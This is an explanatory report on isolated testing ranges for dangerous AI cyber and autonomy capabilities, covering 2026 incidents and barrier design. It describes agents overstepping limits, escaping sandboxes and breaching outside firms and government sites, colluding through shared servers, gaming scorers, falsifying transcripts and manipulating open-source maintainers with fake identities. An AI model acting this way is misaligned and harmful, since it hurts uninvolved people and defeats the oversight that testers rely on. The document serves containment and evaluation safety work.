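# Testing ranges for dangerous AI capabilities: isolation, precedents and who should run them

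## Why dangerous AI tests might need a site of their own

A testing range for dangerous AI capabilities is a dedicated site, with its own machines, targets, staff and rules, for finding out how much harm an AI model could do. The capabilities tested are mainly attacking computer networks and acting for long periods without human help. AI developers, government bodies and independent testing groups already run such tests, each in its own computing environment. In the summer of 2026, several of these tests reached real companies and people. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that cybersecurity experts think models with the strongest hacking abilities may need a fully cordoned-off environment. A few weeks later, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, urged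 Congress to fund secure cyber ranges, which are networks of real or simulated machines built to be attacked and defended.

### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Separate tests cover what the model tends to do and what its developer permits. A chatbot that refuses every request for malicious code may still be able to write it, so testers can't find out whether it can just by asking.

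A model by itself takes in text and puts out text. To test its hacking ability, evaluators turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as a command line, and letting it work on a task over many steps. The connecting software, called scaffolding, passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and helps the model recover from errors. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from the leading companies, relies heavily on "capture the flag" challenges. In these, as AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explained in 2024, testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a target computer system, and the agent passes if it finds the flag. A program can score the result without a human judge.

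Autonomy evaluations test whether an agent could sustain itself without people, for example by obtaining computing power or money, or by copying itself. AISI has used a simplified self-replication task for this. Most of the evidence so far comes from cyber tests, so the rest of this overview covers only those.

### Why testers remove the safeguards

When an agent breaks into a machine, testers know it is capable of doing so, but they learn much less when it fails. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one, because testers have no way to know whether better tools or further training would have turned a failure into a success. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases on a benchmark that asked models to exploit a common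 class of memory error. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts.

Computing budget has a similar effect. Most evaluations cap how much processing an agent may use, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) showed that raising the cap changes the measured capability. The Decoder's report on the work put the gain in success rates at up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, with cyber tasks among those that gained most. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the testing company Irregular, found that evaluators need large budgets to see what recent models can do.

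Refusals also hide a model's ability, so AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that makes it decline harmful requests, and for a way to switch off the separate filters that detect misuse. It also asks for fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples the tester chooses. American practice is similar. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), said that developers frequently give CAISI models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. AISI went further in its cyber tests and gave agents access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) called these choices common practice in the field.

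The public never gets the helpful-only version, so its score alone may be a poor measure of the product's risk. AISI tests both versions. Testing the one with safeguards shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model, and testing the helpful-only one shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Barnett and Thiergart's reasoning supports this, since a finding of "no serious misuse risk" holds only if the evaluators are better at drawing out dangerous abilities than the attackers are. But a helpful-only model with good tools, a large budget and a route to the internet is also the most dangerous configuration anyone is likely to run, and changes that make the test more accurate tend to make the agent harder to contain during it.

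### Where the tests run now

Developers test models in their own research environments, often before the models are finished. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) noted that models at this stage may not yet have completed their safety training. Government institutes also run tests. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) report that AISI tested 30 models in two years. They also list the main independent evaluators, including METR, which measures how much substantial general-purpose work an AI can do, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals.

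Much of this work happens on rented machines. AISI and METR both built their research platforms on Amazon's cloud, and METR's documentation, *Inspect Hawk*, describes a system for running large batches of evaluations there. CAISI's agreements with developers also provide for testing in classified environments.

The evaluators do share software. AISI gives away Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests, and a set of sandboxes to go with it. A sandbox is a software enclosure that limits which files, machines and networks an agent can reach. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, CAISI, METR and Apollo have all adopted these sandboxes. But when AISI published its engineering methods in June 2026, it described the supporting infrastructure as "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation."

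In most outside tests, the model stays with its developer and the evaluator queries it over a network connection. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they sometimes have days where they used to have weeks, on a connection that they share with other testers and that cuts them off at a usage cap. Companies give this access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher.

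### Five hazards

Five things can go wrong in a dangerous capability test, and a precaution against one of them may do nothing for another.

1. The agent acts on systems or people outside the test.
2. Someone steals the model's weights.
3. Test materials, or software flaws that the agent has newly found, leak.
4. The result misleads.
5. The test itself strengthens the dangerous capability.

A containment failure occurs when an agent affects the outside world, even if it did not break out. In AISI's July 2026 incident, the testers had deliberately left internet access open, and the agents used it.

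The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Theft would harm the developer, and it also undermines the test, because a reassuring result may rest on the assumption that attackers lack something the evaluators had, such as a version without refusals. Barnett and Thiergart therefore regard protecting the weights as critical to any safety argument that relies on this assumption. Outside access has led to a leak before. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure rather than theft. If an evaluator only queries the model remotely, the evaluator's machines hold no weights to steal, but a thief who obtained the evaluator's login could still use the version without refusals.

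Test materials include the tasks, their solutions and the techniques that draw out a model's abilities. Some are valuable. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark made of serious, unpublished software flaws, and that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Agents may also find new flaws during a test. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (2026), engineers had models search for flaws in a replica of the institute's own research platform. One model chained five steps into a route from an ordinary researcher's account to other users' data, at a cost of under £150. AISI has since closed the route, but until then the record of that run showed how to reach other users' data on a government testing platform.

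Test results can understate or overstate what a model can do. AISI has warned that bugs in a task can stop an agent from solving it, which makes the model look weaker than it is. A model might also recognise the test and deliberately underperform. Cheating makes a model look stronger, because an agent that finds the answer instead of working it out has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Understating a model's capabilities is probably the more dangerous error, because developers use the results to help choose their protections.

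The last hazard is that testing can make a model more dangerous. If prompts and tools fail to bring out a capability, testers looking for the model's limit can train it on the dangerous task itself, rewarding each success. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) argues that if the capability stays absent even after such training, the developer has a stronger case that the model is safe. But if the training works, the testers now hold a model that is better at the dangerous task. AISI acknowledged in 2024 that evaluators' work might produce systems riskier than the originals, which would then need correspondingly stronger protection. The training may also fail to show whether the model has the capability. *Exploration Hacking* is mostly about models that detect the aim of the training and deliberately underperform, so that the hidden ability is never rewarded.

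### One test from request to result

Suppose a developer plans to release a model and asks a government institute whether the model could break into a small company's network. The institute will want to do most of the work before the model arrives. AISI writes down the tasks, the scoring and a draft of the report in advance because the time for testing is short. For this request, the staff build a dozen virtual machines that imitate an office network and hide a flag on one of them. From then on, the solution can leak. The task may also contain a mistake, which can mislead the agent as well as spoil the score. In some of AISI's runs in July 2026, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope.

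Next, the developer gives the institute access to a helpful-only version of the model with the misuse filters off. The institute then has to guard its credentials if it connects over a network, or the model itself if the developer delivers a copy of the weights. Delivering a copy adds one more site from which the model could be stolen.

The testers then spend some days adjusting prompts and tools on practice tasks. They keep the real tasks back, because a model that has already practised on them will score too high. They may also fine-tune the model on attack exercises, which can strengthen the capability they are testing.

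When the run begins, the model reads the instructions and proposes a command, such as a scan of the network for machines that respond. In AISI's design, the model and the control program, Inspect, both run outside the sandbox. Inspect sends the command into the sandbox for execution and returns the output to the model, which then proposes another command. This continues until the model finds the flag or exhausts its budget. The commands run on a real computer, so if any route leads from the sandbox to the internet, the next scan may reach somebody else's machine. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), cautions testers against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards to manage this risk, and in a test like this one the developer has already turned off many of those safeguards.

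If the agent returns the flag, the scoring program records a success, but someone still has to read the transcript to see whether the agent broke in by the intended route, found a leftover password file or copied the answer from an earlier run. They also have to read the transcript after a failure, in case a crashed server was the cause. The institute then sends its report to the developer. It keeps the transcript, a list of any real flaws the agent discovered, and possibly a fine-tuned model that is better at hacking than the developer's version. It has to protect or delete all of these after the test.

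### What "dedicated" and "shared" would change

A military proving ground is land that an armed force sets aside for firing weapons whose behaviour it does not yet fully know. Its staff keep a wide area clear in case shots go wrong, place instruments around the targets, and decide when firing may begin and must stop. The comparison with AI testing is useful only up to a point, because an AI system, unlike a shell, might try to escape the test site.

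Using a site only for these tests is the part of the idea that bears most directly on containment. An agent that escapes its sandbox there would find other test machines, whereas on a general research platform it may find other researchers' data and credentials, as AISI's exercise on its own cloud demonstrated. Permanent staff could also watch every run and stop it if needed. But a dedicated site would not prevent misleading results, and it may cause some if the isolation leaves the agent without tools that a real attacker would have. The site also stays connected to the outside for as long as the model runs on the developer's servers.

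Whether to share a site is a separate choice from whether to build a dedicated one. One developer could build a dedicated site for itself, and several organisations could share a platform on rented machines. Sharing would spread the cost of good targets and skilled staff, and it would let different models face the same test under the same conditions. It would also put several companies' most dangerous models and a store of unpublished flaws behind one set of defences, making that site the one a spy would most want to break into. Sharing therefore makes it much harder to put off deciding whether a government body, a consortium, a contractor or a developer should run the site.

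Most tests may not need a separate site. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident, tightened its existing environment, and could resume most evaluation activity within about two months, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The case for a separate site has to rest on any tests that remain too dangerous for an improved ordinary environment. It also matters when the site receives models. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that a capable, misaligned model would do its damage "during training or internal evals already." If he is right, a site that receives models only shortly before release would get the most dangerous ones after they had already done damage.

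## Tests that reached real companies and people in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted on systems or people outside the test. Some testers had deliberately given the agents outbound access, meaning any route for traffic to leave the test environment. Others meant to seal the environment but set it up wrongly. In OpenAI's largest case, the agents got past a barrier. An air gap (no network connection between the test machines and the outside world) would guard against setup errors with little effect on the test, but a test that needs the live internet can't run behind one.

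### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. In July, OpenAI ran it with tens of thousands of agents. Most of the trouble came from a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI had switched off the misuse filters for both models.

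Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct connection to the internet. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them get it from an internal package server that fetched public software for them. All the agents used the same server, so it connected the sandboxes to each other and, indirectly, to the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May during training runs, when agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach started leaving notes for one another on the package server. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need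 to stop it. The agents carried on until the server failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July.

A day later, agents had reached the internet again by exploiting a different flaw in the same software, which its maker did not know about. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold material about their test. Between 10 and 13 July they used login credentials that other people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, copy four private code repositories and take some internal data. They went from a single worker to administrative access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its first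 public statement that the agents also used four accounts on four other services. One account served as a relay and another as storage.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had made contact through the package server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

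The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's first statement said they were looking for test solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. They had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each one. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. If that is right, hundreds of agents broke into a company partly to get round a check that did not exist. The investigators' account is probably the better one, because they had access to the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI's staff had barely begun to analyse on 21 July.

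Their counts are still estimates. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and the agents under study had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. The investigation also did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

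Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped it and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI got in touch the next day only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's research systems led to a separate investigation. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, told Hugging Face and publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model. The clean-up included removing 22 administrator accounts that the models had created for themselves.

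This case belongs under "barrier overcome" because the agents had to find and exploit an unknown flaw to get out. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents misuse the same server in May and June. The company says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. A rule to halt the run at any such sign might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion without any change to the network.

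### Smaller breaches of OpenAI's limits

OpenAI described a separate incident on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its connection to the Hugging Face break-in. According to a brief mention in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code, and OpenAI paused the model.

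Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reported in September that six independent investigations had shown OpenAI agents using more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication earlier in the year. Some were old, obscure wikis that anyone can edit. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* adds that the agents were trying to cheat on a test in which OpenAI had restricted them from posting on the web.

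Reuters noted that none of this amounted to hacking. OpenAI had classed an earlier case on a German wiki as model misalignment, which it handled separately from security incidents, and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour during tests (eSecurity Planet, *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*). But an agent that writes on a stranger's website has affected a system outside the test, so these cases are also minor containment failures. They make any total for 2026 uncertain, because the number depends on which odd behaviour a developer counts as an incident and on whether outsiders look for cases.

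### Test environments that should have been sealed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it published the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Staff reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

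All six used test environments belonging to the testing company Irregular. The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges without misuse filters, though they kept their safety training. Anthropic told them in the prompt they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online.

The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke in. It extracted credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, where it stayed up for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to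 get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before concluding that the target was real and stopping.

Anthropic found only basic techniques in these runs, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no attempt by a model to break out of its environment. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That reading fits the research model, which stopped, better than it fits Opus 4.7, which carried on in all four of its runs after eventually recognising that the system was real.

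Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the total covers every run where access was possible in principle. The rate could be far higher among runs where the connection was actually open and the model had a reason to use it.

The break-ins had gone unnoticed since as early as April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations. It had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had detected anything.

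OpenAI had a nearly identical case. On 29 July, Irregular told the company that an OpenAI model, also operating on the false premise that it had no internet access, had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The model had then found and used credentials for the site. OpenAI (2026) attributed the access to a misconfiguration and said that Irregular had paused the evaluations and found no effects beyond the site's own data.

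A week later, on 5 August, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Moon (2026), in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*, reports that Meta attributed the model's internet access to a mistake by its evaluation partner. Much less is public about this case than about the others, and the explanation of the cause comes from Meta itself.

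It is unclear whether anyone at Irregular made a technical mistake. Anthropic described both a "misconfiguration" that neither company knew about and a "misunderstanding" between them. But a source told Axios that the sandboxes had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on how such tests should run (*Axios' Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing (2026)*). If so, one party granted the access on purpose while the other told the model it had none. The cases still belong with the barriers set up wrongly, because the developers were relying on isolation that didn't exist. The remedy would differ, however, because organisations with different ideas of the right setting need a written agreement as well as a technical check for bad settings before each run.

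OpenAI said Irregular had told it of related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment", so one faulty setup exposed more than one developer's models. A shared range serving every large developer would spread its mistakes even more widely, but it would have to correct each one only once.

### AISI's open connection

AISI, by contrast, had deliberately left the internet connection open. Its test compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges for a total of 122 runs, and in each run an agent had to break through a simulated network to reach a flag. AISI found that in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol.

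Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs. The others came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five, and none came from the 44 runs with the other five models. It would be a mistake to treat these as stable rates, because the runs were not independent and a single bad run may have led to several more. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, which left public messages inviting others on the same challenge to reuse its accounts. Later agents did so. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

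A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's internal systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. Only the wording of the task limited what the agents did elsewhere. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but it gave no instructions about what they could do on the open internet. AISI already applied fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges.

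In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful programs. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

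The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, and nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said detection after the fact would not be enough. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there, informed OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. It also planned an independent review by METR.

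Unlike the developers in the Irregular cases, AISI had weighed the risk and judged open access acceptable for earlier generations of models. It admitted that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as the models improved.

### Australian government websites

The Australian case least resembles a dangerous capability test. In June, an OpenAI model was researching the cost of public healthcare in Australia, a task unrelated to hacking, when it reached non-public parts of a website that publishes Medicare statistics. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the access occurred "during internal training and evaluation".

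Accounts of the damage vary. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that claim in late September. Both sides said there was no evidence of access to personal records. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said nothing had compromised the system itself, which is hard to reconcile with Albanese's claim about the files.

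OpenAI's agents also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and Victoria's health department, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI judged its agents' activity at another Australian body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to be consistent with ordinary public access. Over the summer, its agents had also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website.

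OpenAI discovered the Australian incidents in mid-August, while checking its past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in. It did not notify the agency that runs the Medicare site until 10 September, and Albanese made the matter public two weeks later. The company apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It has since blocked live internet access in the environments concerned and now gives the agents saved copies of web pages instead. This fix implies that OpenAI had given the agents live internet access in June, so the case belongs with AISI's as one in which access was granted on purpose.

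*OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce found OpenAI agents had also probed data providers for weaknesses during other routine tasks.

### Broken tasks and late discovery

An open or breakable route explains how an agent could get out, but not why it looked for a way out. In several of the cases, the agent faced a task that was impossible or appeared to be. The agents that began the traffic on OpenAI's package server mostly had impossible tasks. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the model could not reach its simulated target. AISI's faulty prompt gave some agents the impression that their task could not be done.

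Checking that every task is solvable would therefore be an easy but only partial precaution. AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 published its package because it spotted an opportunity, without first getting stuck. A test meant to find the limit of a model's ability also has to include tasks that the model will fail, and these may look much the same to the agent as broken ones.

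The testers were also slow to notice the incidents. AISI took three days, and OpenAI took about nine to connect its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. The Australian access went undiscovered for about two months, and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents for about three. No tester in these cases stopped an agent before it had acted on an outside system. Much of what limited the harm came from outsiders who had never agreed to take part: Hugging Face's security team, a volunteer reviewing code, and the software registry, whose automatic checks removed Mythos 5's package. Other targets had no such defences, or at least noticed nothing.

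### What an air gap would have changed

An air gap would have kept the agents from reaching outside systems in all of these cases, if the model itself had also run inside the isolated network. The cases differ in how much of the test could still have been run.

| Case | How agents reached the outside | Could the test have run behind an air gap? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Overcame a barrier | Yes, with the software packages loaded beforehand |
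| Anthropic, three organisations | Barrier set up wrongly | Yes; Anthropic believed there was no connection |
| OpenAI, website breached in Irregular's test | Barrier set up wrongly | Yes; the design called for isolation |
| Meta, one company | Barrier set up wrongly, by Meta's account | Probably |
| AISI, open-source project and its maintainers | Access granted on purpose | Not as designed |
| OpenAI, Australian government sites | Access granted on purpose | Not as designed |

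An air gap would have taken almost nothing away from the tests at Irregular, unless the Axios source is right that the open connection was there for realism. ExploitGym would have needed more preparation, because its agents had to install software and someone would have had to guess in advance what they would try to install. The agents could still have attacked the exercise's own targets, which is what the benchmark measures.

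Even so, an air gap would not have prevented part of the OpenAI incident. The agents found each other, divided up the work and took over the package server without leaving OpenAI's network, and on 19 July they gained control of other research infrastructure in the same way. All of this could happen on a sealed site if the agents there shared a server. It would then damage the site's own machines and the results of any other test running at the same time.

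AISI's evaluation is the hard case because it was meant to imitate an attacker with internet access, and an air-gapped test would have measured less. How much less depends on why the agents needed the connection. AISI said they had to download tools. A well-stocked local library could supply most of those, but not everything an attacker might look up during an operation, such as a newly published flaw. The 19 actions are also a finding that no sealed test could have produced in the same form, because they involved real people who had not agreed to be part of an experiment. No evaluator could defend setting out to collect such evidence, however informative.

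The Australian case raises a different difficulty. The task was to look things up online, so an air gap would have made it impossible, though the saved pages that OpenAI now uses might work nearly as well. But nobody would have thought to use a secure range for a model reading about healthcare costs, or for the training runs in May, when an agent stuck on a spreadsheet made the first attempt to get through the package server. Both cases support Hobbhahn's argument about damage done during training.

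## Software, network and physical barriers

A testing range could put eight kinds of barrier between an agent and the outside world. From the inside out, they are a container, a virtual machine, a separate computer, a network that blocks outbound traffic by default, dedicated hardware, an air gap, a one-way transfer device and a controlled building. The inner barriers are mostly software, and a tester can copy them thousands of times at little cost. The outer ones are physical and slow down everyone who works behind them.

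### Containers, virtual machines and separate computers

A container confines a program to its own files, processes and network connections. If an agent deletes every file it can find or searches for passwords, it reaches only what is in the container. Containers start in about a second and need little memory, so an evaluator can run thousands at once. However, a container shares an operating system with everything else on the computer. A flaw in that system's core, or a setting that gives the container more privileges than it needs, can let the agent take over the whole computer and every other container on it.

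A sandbox can also reveal more than testers intend. In an experiment that AISI described in April 2026, staff ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did not have to break out of the sandbox to do this. Such clues could help a model recognise that it is being tested.

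A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor separates it from the real computer. An agent that breaks out of a container inside a virtual machine is still inside the virtual machine, and it needs a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the real computer. Hypervisor flaws are rarer because a hypervisor exposes much less code to the agent than a full operating system does. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, though stripped-down "micro" versions have narrowed the difference.

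OpenAI's agents got through some of these layers in July. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 9 July two agents independently took control of the virtual machines that housed their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet. The network controls blocked it, but it got out through the package server, which the network rules allowed it to use. AISI released the first systematic benchmark for sandbox escape in March 2026, and research on the subject also gives testers little reason to trust a software enclosure as the only barrier around a strong model.

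The next step is to give the test its own physical computer. If an agent escapes its virtual machine, the computer holds no other researcher's work for it to read or damage. The main drawback is idle capacity, since a test that needs a twentieth of the processor still occupies the whole machine. The computer also usually remains on the organisation's ordinary network, and administrators manage it with the same tools and accounts that control many other machines. A separate computer would not have closed the route through misconfigured cloud services that AISI's engineers found on their own platform.

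### Blocking outbound traffic

On most office networks, a computer can connect to any outside address that nobody has prohibited. A default-deny network drops every outgoing connection unless someone has approved the destination in advance, so it also protects targets that nobody thought to prohibit. When Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name, a default-deny network would have dropped the connection. It would probably also have blocked the traffic that exposed AISI's incident. AISI reported that the agent was sending data through a network that hides where traffic comes from, and no tester would have approved that network.

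The approved list is also the weak point, because each destination on it can give an agent a route to whatever that destination can reach, as with OpenAI's package server. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct access is insufficient when agents can exploit a shared service that leads outside. The list also tends to grow. An agent that can't install a tool may fail for a reason unrelated to its ability, which makes its score misleadingly low, so staff have a good reason to approve another destination each time this happens.

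The other weakness is that this barrier consists of settings, and an error in them isn't visible until somebody tests them. The developers who used Irregular's environment believed it was closed. A tester could guard against this by having a small program inside the sandbox try to contact an outside address before each run, and cancelling the run if it succeeds. The check takes seconds. It would miss most indirect routes but would probably have caught the open connection at Irregular.

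### Dedicated hardware and the air gap

Dedicated hardware extends the separation from one computer to everything that supports the test. The range has its own network switches, storage, package server and login system, which no other team uses. This limits how far an agent can spread inside the organisation. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents went from the package server to the system that managed a whole research cluster, where they found credentials for the company's cloud services. A range with its own login system and no ties to those services would have held no such credentials. The organisation has to pay for a second copy of equipment it already has, which may stand unused between tests, and for staff to maintain it. Dedicated hardware may still have a link to the outside, if only for maintenance.

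An air gap removes that link, so a software flaw can't send data over it. A wrong setting is also much less likely to open a connection, since someone would have to plug in a cable or leave a wireless device switched on. The remaining risks are whatever people carry across the gap and any damage the agent can do to the range itself.

An air gap makes more work for the tester. Somebody has to carry in every software package, test task and security update by hand, and carry the results out. If a run crashes at night, nobody can log in from home to restart it. The model also has to run on the isolated machines, so the range has to obtain and protect a copy of the weights.

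### One-way devices and the building

A one-way transfer device, or data diode, lets data through in one direction only. Many consist of an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so that no software can reverse the flow. A diode pointing inward lets staff send updates into the range without giving the agent a way to send anything out. One pointing outward lets people watch the test and collect results from outside without being able to send commands in.

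Files can cause harm in either direction. Incoming files may contain malicious code or the solution to a task, and outgoing files contain text written by the agent, which may affect the program or person who reads it. Diodes are also awkward to use because most network software needs the receiver to confirm that data arrived, and a diode can't carry the confirmation back. Installing a diode in each direction recreates a two-way connection, though it is slower and easier to inspect than an ordinary cable.

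The building's locks, guards, searches and phone ban make it harder for a visitor to plug in a device or for an employee to leave with a drive. They do little to stop an employee whose job is to carry drives in and out, or one whom the agent has persuaded to help it. In July, AISI's agent tried to persuade strangers to run its programs, and it would be easier for an agent to reach staff who read its transcripts all day. A controlled building also rules out remote work, which makes hiring harder, and requires outside evaluators to travel there.

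### What several barriers are worth

Suppose that each run of a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a containment failure. A single run then stays contained with probability 0.9999. If the runs are independent, the chance that 10,000 of them all stay contained is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

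Developers already run tests on this scale. Anthropic's review covered 141,006 runs, and OpenAI used tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Keeping the chance of any failure in 10,000 runs to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in a million per run.

Stacking barriers seems an easy way to get there. If three barriers each fail 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is one in a million. But suppose that one flaw would defeat all three, such as an administrator's password that works on each of them and that the agent can find. If that flaw is present once in a thousand, the probability of a complete failure becomes

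0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the common flaw. A fourth barrier with the same password would make no noticeable difference, whereas halving the chance of the common flaw would halve the total.

The risk over many runs depends on how the flaw arises. If staff reconfigure the barriers for every run and make a fatal mistake once in a thousand times, at least one failure in 10,000 runs is practically certain. Checking the barriers before each run would help. If the flaw is instead part of the site's design, there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the site has it, but if it does, every run is exposed. To find such a flaw, outsiders should attack the design before anyone uses it.

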